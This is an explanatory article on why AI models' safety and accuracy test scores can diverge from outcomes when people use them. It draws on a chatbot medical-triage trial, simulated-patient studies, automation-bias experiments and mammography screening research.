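# When human use reverses the result of an AI model's safety test

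## How people's behaviour can overturn a model's safety score

Before releasing an AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, a company usually tests whether it gives dangerous or false answers. Staff send the model a prepared set of requests, score the replies and publish the share that were acceptable. Auditors and regulators increasingly use these figures. But whether a reply does good or harm depends mostly on what people do with it, and people differ greatly in what they ask, how much they believe the answer and whether they check it. A model can therefore score well and still leave its users no better off, or worse off, than before, or score poorly and do little damage because its users catch its mistakes.

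A *model-level test* scores a model's outputs for fixed inputs, with no real user involved. An *in-use outcome* is what a person using the system decides, does or suffers.

### What a model-level test measures

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) split a safety test into a set of prompts and a scorer, usually another language model with written instructions, that judges each reply safe or unsafe. The score is the share of replies judged unsafe. They ran five published safety tests on 13 openly available models and had every scorer judge the replies to every set of prompts. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that test's own scorer marked 97% of replies unsafe. The JailbreakBench scorer, which counts a reply as unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details, marked about 12% of the same replies unsafe. So the score depends heavily on the measuring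 procedure, even before any user is involved.

Company tests have the same basic design. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model) gives a "harmless response rate" for harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The rate was 94.67% for the model without added instructions and 99.53% with the standing instructions that Anthropic uses on its consumer website. Anthropic also tests longer conversations, but another Claude model plays the user. The card describes some work with people, including panels of experts and non-experts who probed the model for help with biological and chemical weapons, but this work is separate from the harmless response rate.

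In one of the failures in Anthropic's test, the model refused to name a dose for an injection but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and flagged replies of this kind for their procedural detail, although many of them discouraged drug use. The failure rate doesn't show whether such a reply harms or protects its reader, because that depends on who the reader is.

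A model's error rate also depends on which requests go into the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from real conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

Test prompts tend to contain all the information needed to score the response, while a real user may not mention an illness, a debt or a child in the house. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) compared safety scores from an evaluator that knew the user's circumstances with scores from one that did not. The informed evaluator gave lower scores, especially for vulnerable users. Adding details that users might realistically mention raised the scores for vulnerable users slightly but did not close the gap.

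The effect of a model's answer also depends on how far the user believes it. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) summarises work by Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people's trust in a language model's answers does not match the answers' reliability, and that detailed explanations can inflate confidence. A wrong answer does little harm if the user checks it before acting. Finally, the effect depends on what the user would have done without the model, because a mediocre answer helps somebody who would have guessed but harms somebody who would have rung an expert.

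*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), proposes three layers of testing: capability, which covers the model and its outputs; human interaction, which covers the people who use it; and systemic impact, which covers effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment. For misinformation, a capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements. Testing whether people believe those statements requires a study of users, because belief depends on who reads them and how the product labels them. Whether the statements damage public knowledge depends on such things as fact-checking institutions. Weidinger and colleagues called capability tests "critical, but insufficient". When they collected the safety evaluations known to them up to October 2023, they found few at the human-interaction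 and systemic layers.

In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue for the middle layer. They object that most tests look at single exchanges, assume one universal user and measure what a model can do rather than its effect on people. For example, a test can find manipulative language in a reply without showing that the language changes anybody's decision. They propose studying conversations over many turns and measuring changes in users' beliefs and actions. They would keep static tests too, arguing that once experiments with people have tied a model behaviour to a harm, a static test for that behaviour can stand in for the experiment.

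### How users change the result

*Overtrust* means relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that repeated satisfactory use increases people's reliance faster than is warranted, and that severe failures may be too rare to reduce it again. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how often this happens.

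*Automation bias* is the habit of letting a system's advice replace one's own search for evidence. It leads people to accept the advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that an omission is more dangerous when the model has high test scores, because users trust the model and do not look for what it left out.

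*Risk compensation* means taking less care because a safeguard makes an activity feel safer. The standard example is Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of seat-belt laws. According to *Alignment Backfire* (2026), the laws were associated with more aggressive driving, which offset part of the protection. A partial offset still leaves a net gain in safety, so risk compensation alone does not show that a safeguard backfired.

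*Displacement* happens when a system refuses or blocks users and they turn to another source, which may be worse. A refusal that scores as safe can then lead to more harm than a careful answer would have, depending on where people go and how many go there.

In *failed communication*, the user leaves out a fact that the model needs, or the model gives good advice that the user misreads or disregards. This can happen even when the user doesn't trust the model too much. Bean and colleagues observed it in a trial in which members of the public used chatbots to decide whether to seek medical care.

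### Shortfall, null result and reversal

These mechanisms can reduce a model's advantage, eliminate it or reverse it. Which of these a study has found depends on its *comparator*, which is what it compares the in-use outcome with (no AI, another tool or another model).

In a *shortfall*, people with the system do worse than the system alone but better than the comparator. Suppose a tax chatbot answers 95% of test questions correctly. Its users fill in 80% of their forms correctly, while people with only a printed guide manage 65%, so the chatbot still helps even though its users score lower than it does.

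In a *null result*, people who use the system do no better than the comparison group, even though the model scored well on its own. Suppose a phone app recognises 90% of poisonous mushrooms in test photographs. Foragers who carry the app avoid 70% of the poisonous mushrooms they find, the same share as foragers who carry a mushroom guidebook.

In a *reversal*, the option that tested better does worse in use. Suppose one chatbot flags 80% of avalanche-prone slopes in a test and a second flags 90%. Skiers using the first end up on a dangerous slope on 5 trips in 100, compared with 8 in 100 for skiers using the second, because the second group has stopped reading the official avalanche bulletin.

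In the tax chatbot example, changing only the comparator can change the result. If callers to a telephone helpline also get 80% of their forms right, the shortfall becomes a null result. If callers get 88% right, and the helpline staff had scored only 90% on the test questions, the result is a reversal. Where the comparator is no AI at all, there is no second test score to compare with the model's. The model's good score then serves as a prediction that it will help, and the result is a reversal if people do worse with it than without it.

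*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) shows the same thing with real data from an experiment in which 120 senior medical students used software to prescribe drugs for invented patients. Each case contained one drug that would be dangerous for that patient. In some cases, the software gave a correct alert. In others, it gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one. In a third group of cases, there were no alerts. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and told them to always check against a built-in drug reference.

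Students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of cases without alert software, 8.3% with correct alerts, and 77.8% with incorrect alerts. When the faulty software failed to flag the drug, students therefore did worse than they did on their own. The baseline without software is needed to show this automation bias, because comparing correct and incorrect alerts shows only that correct ones are better.

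The same figures also show why a bad effect in some cases does not amount to a reversal overall. If students kept behaving as they did in the experiment, software that was right in more than about 41% of cases would still leave fewer dangerous drugs unnoticed than no software. That threshold also depends on which outcomes are counted. Students wrongly withheld the safe drug in 64.3% of cases with a false alarm, against 7.4% with no alerts and 5.3% with correct alerts. If a withheld safe drug counts as much as a missed dangerous one, the software has to be right in about two-thirds of cases to match the results without software. Both calculations assume that students would be just as careful with better software, which is doubtful.

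### The arithmetic of errors and catches

For a system that gives answers, a simple product describes how much harm gets past the user:

harm in use = model error rate × share of errors the user misses

A model that makes fewer errors in testing can do worse in use if its users catch a smaller share of them. For example, if model A gets 10% of answers wrong and its users catch 60% of those errors, then 0.10 × 0.40 = 4% of all its answers are uncaught errors. If model B gets only 6% wrong but its users catch just 20% of those errors, the figure is 0.06 × 0.80 = 4.8%.

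B is as safe as A when the errors that B's users miss equal A's 4%. If *c* is the share of B's errors that users catch, then 0.06 × (1 − *c*) = 0.04, so *c* is one-third. B is the safer choice if users catch more than a third of its errors.

| | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Share users catch | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Model B, users as careful as A's | 60 | 60% | 24 |
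| Model B at break-even | 60 | 33.3% | 40 |
| Model B, less careful users | 60 | 20% | 48 |

Users' care has to fall a long way for the result to reverse. They can catch 60% of A's errors and barely more than a third of B's, and B is still safer. If B's error rate were under 4%, B would be safer than A even if nobody checked its output, because users cannot miss more errors than the model makes. Careless use therefore cancels small improvements in a model much more easily than large ones.

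The catch rate can fall when a model gets better. One reason is *automation complacency*, the tendency to pay less attention to a machine that usually works. According to the 2019 paper *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Another possible reason is that a better model's remaining errors are harder to spot.

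The formula is crude because it treats all errors as equally serious, so 48 trivial mistakes look worse than 40 grave ones. It also leaves out users who reject correct answers. The error rate used should be the rate on what real users type, which may differ from the rate on test prompts. The formula doesn't cover displacement, since a person who gets a refusal has no answer to check.

The same reasoning applies when the comparison is with a person working without AI. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, considers a laboratory researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 60%. A hazard gets through only if both miss it, which happens 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% of the time, against 20% for the researcher alone. Radpour argues that a tool with a mediocre test score can therefore still be useful. But the 8% assumes that the researcher stays as alert as before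 and acts on every warning, and Radpour identifies uncritical deference to a wrong AI as the most dangerous case. If the researcher relaxes and spots only half of the hazards that the assistant misses, 0.50 × 0.40 = 20% get through, the same as without the assistant. If the researcher spots fewer than half, the assistant makes the laboratory less safe.

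## Members of the public deciding whether to seek medical care

The laboratory example assumes that the researcher and the AI assistant have the same facts. A chatbot asked about a headache has only what the patient typed, and patients often don't know which details matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) cites a survey in which one in six American adults reported consulting a chatbot for health information at least once a month. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) The paper reports a randomised trial of whether chatbots help the public work out what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care.

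### The trial and its two outcomes

Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario suggested. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so readers had to work out which facts mattered.

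Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups (340, 343 and 314 people) used a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The 301 people in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of them used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a level of care and named the conditions that had led them to it.

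For the model-level test, the researchers gave the full scenarios straight to the models and collected 600 answers from each.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names a relevant condition at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
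| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group, who had a search engine and their own knowledge, named relevant conditions more often than any of the chatbot groups. Their odds of naming at least one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the share who succeed divided by the share who fail, so if 34.5% of chatbot users succeeded, about 48% of the control group did. The control group was also better at naming "red flag" conditions, the more serious ones on the doctors' lists. These results reverse what testing the models alone suggested, since on their own they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time.

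The groups did not differ detectably in how often they chose the right level of care. About 43% of all responses were right, roughly twice what random guessing would achieve. The models alone had a smaller advantage over users here than in naming conditions. They picked the right level 56.3% of the time on average, and Llama 3's 48.8% was not significantly better than its users' accuracy. With 600 responses per group, the trial could also easily have missed a real gain of five percentage points.

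People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 tended to choose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that using the chatbots made people choose more or less urgent care.

Summaries of the trial often merge its two outcomes, naming conditions and choosing care. A news item, Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, described both as "no better than the control group". This wording, which also appears in Bean and colleagues' abstract, hides the reversal. On their institute's website, Bean and colleagues tell readers that they are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming conditions but not for choosing care. Choosing care matters more for safety because it determines whether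 somebody with a bleed around the brain goes to hospital or rests at home. A wrong idea of the cause does harm less directly, for example by affecting what the patient tells the doctor.

### Where the right answers got lost

When given the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversations, where the models had only what users told them, a relevant condition came up 69% of the time on average, a drop of about 26 percentage points. Users named a relevant condition in their final answers at most about 35% of the time, a further drop of at least 34 points. At most about half of the conversations that contained a relevant condition therefore ended with the user naming one.

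To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Several users mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the answers they got. Because the sample was small, the share of incomplete first messages across all 1,800 conversations could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 70%.

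The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that had little to do with the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model gave an incomplete American phone number and advised calling the Australian emergency line, although all the participants lived in Britain. Similar messages could also produce very different replies. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in nearly the same words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

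Users had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users' final lists contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than random picks from the models' suggestions would have been.

Most of this is failed communication rather than overtrust. Two users seemed to give weight to the chatbot's confidence as they would a person's ("the AI seemed pretty confident"), but another deliberately withheld a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it, and some steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes. People who trusted the models too much would have copied down the correct suggestions along with the wrong ones. Medical training does not necessarily solve the problem, since trials of physicians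 using language models have found a similar gap between how the model performs alone and how it performs in use.

Real users' messages raise the error rate in the formula for harm in use. The models failed to name a relevant condition about 5% of the time when given the full scenario, but 27% to 34% of the time in conversation with users.

The models' ranking also changed. Command R+ was the weakest at naming conditions when tested alone, but it mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversations with users. Even so, its users listed the fewest relevant conditions. The margins of error are too wide to rank the three models firmly by how they performed with users, but their scores on the full scenarios would have given a buyer little basis for choosing between them.

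### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Developers commonly test a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, the most widely used set of this kind, that covered the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored at least 60%, the pass mark for human candidates. For each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the researchers compared the exam score with the score of the people who had used that model. The exam score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing care. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated, so the exam scores were of little use for predicting which scenarios would give users trouble.

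A more realistic but still cheap method is to have a second language model play the patient, much as Anthropic has one Claude model play the user when it tests another. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. They also behaved far more uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

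If simulated patients are to replace real ones, they should at least do well on the same scenarios as real people. Bean and colleagues tested this with a regression. A coefficient of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people did too. For choosing the level of care, the coefficients were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three models, so a ten-point difference in the simulation corresponded to two or three points among people. For naming conditions, the coefficients were about zero or slightly negative. The researchers added these comparisons after registering their plan for the main trial, but the results are so far from 1 that this matters little.

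A simulated patient's behavior also depends on the researchers' script. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, turned 1,273 exam cases into conversations between six models and a simulated patient. With a cooperative patient, accuracy stayed within six points of the score on the plain exam questions. When the script made the patient stick to a wrong self-diagnosis, accuracy fell by 7 to 39 points. GPT-4o fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and the older GPT-3.5 from 64.0% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing among four options. A developer who tested only with cooperative patients would have concluded that conversation barely affects a model's accuracy.

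Zuo and colleagues recovered much of the loss by having a separate reasoning model make the diagnosis from the finished conversation. This works only if the conversation contains the relevant facts. The simulated patients always supplied them, though they played down the ones that didn't fit, but many of the real users in Bean's trial left them out.

### How well the findings carry over to today's chatbots

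The participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three they used. More medical knowledge would not have helped much with naming conditions, which the models already did correctly 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but it could have helped with choosing the level of care, which they got right only a little over half the time. Newer models might also ask better questions or state their conclusions more clearly, and the trial found most of the losses in these two areas. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance, but doubt that higher benchmark scores will carry over to real users.

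Almost 16 months passed between the trial's last participant and its publication. By the time a trial with people is published, developers will often have replaced the model it tested, whereas a test of the model alone can be ready on the day of release. No comparable trial of the strongest models of late 2026 seems to have been published. Tests of newer products, such as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, score the product's advice, not what people do with it.

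Another objection is that the participants were not ill and only read about symptoms. Somebody in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to think clearly. The control group read the same scenarios, so the artificial setting could explain the reversal only if it affected chatbot users differently. That is possible, because a chatbot depends more on the user's description than a website with a list of symptoms does. Participants also did not have to act on their choices, which is a common weakness in the field. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, found that the experiments and surveys on symptom assessment relied largely on what people said they would do and not on whether they went to a doctor.

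Participants were paid £2.25 each, which gave them little reason to try hard. The control group was paid the same, so low effort alone doesn't explain why that group did better. Low effort could explain part of the difference if a chatbot takes more work to use well than a search engine. Similar numbers of people dropped out of each group (20 to 30), so nothing suggests that chatbot users lost patience more often.

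The trial's result depends on what the chatbots were compared with as well as on the chatbots. British adults can use the NHS website, a free and well-known site that describes common conditions and explains when to seek help. The same chatbots might help people who would otherwise rely on a worse website or on guesswork. People at home can also use a chatbot and the NHS website together, which the trial was not designed to test.

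A German randomised trial also found no benefit from a language model when people decided what care they needed. Participants made a decision unaided, then decided again after using either a language model or a symptom-assessment app, which typically asks set questions and then recommends a level of care. Accuracy went from 54.8% to 54.2% with the language model and from 53.2% to 64.5% with the app, so people evidently can benefit from software's advice about their symptoms. In interviews, users said they left the gathering and analysis of information to the technology, but combined the information and made the final decision themselves. That may leave them more to do when they use a chatbot. However, the researchers had chosen an app that performs well, and many such apps do not.

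A larger Chinese trial may give a firmer answer. In Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 adults each read one of 48 short cases and answered unaided, then answered again using either a search engine or a DeepSeek model. The team also tested four models alone and 33 physicians on the same cases, so the trial could distinguish a shortfall from a null result or a reversal. The university lists the trial as complete since July 2025, but the registry entry gives no results and no publication seems to have followed.

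One of the study's exclusion rules could favour the chatbot. The researchers excluded people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six minutes, but the cutoff for the search group was three minutes. They also excluded anyone who answered "don't know". The time cutoffs may differ because a chatbot conversation takes longer than a search, but the results still need to be checked with the faster participants included.

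### Systems that question the patient

Doctors ask patients for facts they might not volunteer, and the answers are usually enough for a diagnosis. Hampton and colleagues found in 1975 that the diagnosis a doctor reached from the referral letter and the patient's history alone matched the accepted one in 66 of 80 new outpatients. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) cite that study in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* and argue that most tests of medical chatbots start after the relevant facts have been gathered. A test case usually presents the problem in clear terms, while a patient may begin with "leg sore maybe pulled it". They call this difference the *preformulation gap*.

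One study used four cases that open with a vague, harmless-sounding message and only later reveal a danger. It tested three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as they stood in July 2026, which makes it one of the few studies here to use recent models. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In one case, the patient wrote about vomiting and possible food poisoning, and all three models replied with home care advice and a list of warning signs. The patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be fatal, but none of the models asked about chronic illness or regular medication. Only the message "chest hurt" led all three models to respond with emergency warnings and questions.

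Hua and colleagues then added a short general instruction to ask about urgency first, correct risky plans, recommend a level of care and write a summary that the patient could read to a clinician. The models stopped giving premature advice in their first replies, and 10 of 12 conversations included a summary, compared with none before. However, the instruction did not ensure that the models asked the right questions. In further runs, a simulated patient revealed medical facts only when asked. Before the script disclosed the patient's diabetes, the models' questions had uncovered it in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. Once the models had the crucial facts, they recognised the danger and recommended more urgent care.

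The numbers are small, each case was run only once, and no real patients took part. Bean's results also give reason to doubt that simulated patients answer as real people would. Still, the pattern fits the trial, where the models had the medical knowledge but often lacked facts about the patient's case.

Two other studies from 2026 involved people with real symptoms. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average about 28% more accurate. Versions that worked from standard medical questions included the correct diagnosis among their five suggestions 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for versions that chose their own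 questions, a difference that could be due to chance. A fairly simple interview therefore seems to recover a good part of the information users leave out.

The study scored the chatbot's list, not the user's decision. Participants in Bean's trial chose poorly from about two suggestions, and choosing from five may be harder. The accuracy figures also come only from the 1,228 people who reported a clinician's diagnosis, of whom a panel of doctors examined 517. Someone who stayed home after the chatbot wrongly reassured them would probably not be included.

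*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, a system that takes a medical history by text chat, with 100 patients from a Boston clinic. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. A physician watched every conversation live, ready to stop it if the patient was at risk, but never had to. Afterwards, the physician corrected any errors with the patient.

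The study had no comparison group, and the clinic had already screened out emergencies. The study also excluded people who were pregnant or had mental health complaints, and anyone who could not use a computer for the chat. More importantly, all the patients had decided to seek care and had an appointment before they spoke to AMIE, so the study cannot show whether the system would have helped or harmed that decision.

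Microsoft's MAI-DxO asks the most extensive questions, but so far it has not done so with patients. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system decides what to ask about the patient's history, which examination findings matter and which tests to order, and it revises its working diagnosis as results arrive. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult published cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with reference works and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

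Another language model answered MAI-DxO's questions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, calls this model the Gatekeeper and describes how it releases information on request from a written case record that doctors have already compiled. A real patient may misunderstand a question, forget a drug or leave out an embarrassing detail. The high score is therefore good evidence that the system can choose useful questions and reason from the answers, but it doesn't show how well the system would do with answers from an anxious person at home.

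Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO themselves. EconoTimes reports that the researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones. This would test whether MAI-DxO can get the facts from real people. To learn whether those people then make better decisions about their care, the researchers would also need to compare them with patients who use something else.

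## Clinicians reading scans and answering questions with AI advice

Clinicians should be harder to mislead than the public. They usually have the relevant facts in front of them, and they know enough to question a doubtful suggestion. Radiologists have worked with software in breast screening since the late 1990s, so there is a long record of whether this expertise protects them.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

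Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and the radiologist decides whether to follow them up. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998 after promising studies on test sets of mammograms. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, describe the early supporting evidence as laboratory work that measured how well the programs marked cancers on selected images. This comes close to testing the model alone, because it leaves out what radiologists do with the marks. In 2002 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, raised its payments for CAD. By 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

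Screening studies report two main measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whose mammograms the radiologist flags. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist clears.

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the first large study of CAD in everyday practice. *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), a press release from the US National Institutes of Health, summarises it. Fenton's team analysed 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 from 222,135 women at 43 centres in three states. Seven of the centres adopted CAD during that period, so the team could compare readings there before and after.

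| Seven centres that adopted CAD | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The centres recalled 32% more women for further tests and did 20% more biopsies, but found almost no additional cancers. The rise in sensitivity could be due to chance, because only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with CAD. Fenton's team also compared all 43 centres on a measure that combines sensitivity and specificity, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Readings scored 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. Software that had done well in tests therefore made radiologists less accurate overall, which is a reversal.

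The likely cause is the number of false marks. According to NIH, radiologists had to consider about 2,000 of them for every real cancer the software marked. A radiologist who correctly dismissed 99% of them would still act on 20. A test that counts only the cancers the software marks would not show this problem.

The study was observational, and the seven centres may have changed in other ways when they bought the software. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found a much smaller effect. At centres that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity did not change.

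Lehman and colleagues then studied digital mammography, which had replaced film. They compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without, so the extra false alarms had gone, but CAD had no overall benefit either. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. With CAD, they did find slightly more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that is confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous.

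CAD looked worse in one comparison, which covered the 107 of 271 radiologists who read some mammograms with it and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. If CAD caused that difference, these radiologists missed about six more cancers in every hundred when they used it. Automation bias could explain this, since earlier research found that radiologists were more likely to overlook a visible cancer if the software had not marked it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution, because this was a subgroup analysis and the statistical margin was narrow. The typical radiologist in the subgroup read 93% of mammograms with CAD and often read the rest at different sites, so the two sets of patients may have differed.

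### The MASAI screening trial

Newer software has done much better at the same task. In MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

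In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the AI group, the software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score for every mammogram, but the software marked suspicious areas only on those scored 8 or higher.

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This rate would rise if radiologists relied on the software and it missed cancers. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The difference could be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from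 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. Even an 18% increase is within the 20% limit that the trial was designed to test. Sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

An earlier analysis of the same women found that radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, points out that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Some of the additional cancers may be overdiagnoses. Still, the AI group did at least as well as the control group on every main measure, even though two radiologists read each control mammogram, a harder standard to beat than the single reading common in the United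 States.

The Swedish trial differed from the American experience with CAD in several ways. The older software put up to four marks on an average mammogram, and radiologists had to dismiss nearly all of them. The Swedish software showed marks only on the mammograms it rated most suspicious, and a second radiologist also read the ones it scored as riskiest. It therefore helped direct radiologists' attention, while the older software mostly gave them more to look at. The Swedish software was also about two decades newer. Swedish radiologists recall only about 2% of women, compared with 10% or more at Fenton's centres, so their habits may have differed too. MASAI changed the software and the workflow together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. A buyer who installed the same software but showed marks on every mammogram might not get the same result.

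MASAI also measured radiologists only while they had the software. Studies of colonoscopy give a reason to measure doctors without it too. In one randomised trial covered by Sánchez's review, software that points out suspicious growths during the procedure raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a different study, doctors' detection rate without software fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. That study compared two periods with no control group, so other changes could explain the fall. If doctors did lose skill, though, no test of the software's outputs would reveal it.

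### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Screening trials show the net effect of a system's right and wrong advice. To see how readers respond to the wrong advice alone, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The AI was simulated, and 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong, according to Sánchez. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% of the time when it was wrong.

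The experiment is weaker evidence about whether a real system would do harm. A 30% error rate is very high for a product in clinical use. At that rate, the most experienced readers would average 0.70 × 82.3% + 0.30 × 45.5% = 71.3% correct. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and the readers behaved the same way, they would average 80.5%. But they might check a more reliable system less, as recruiters did in another experiment. Both of Dratsch's figures come from readings with a suggestion, so they don't show whether the radiologists would have done better alone.

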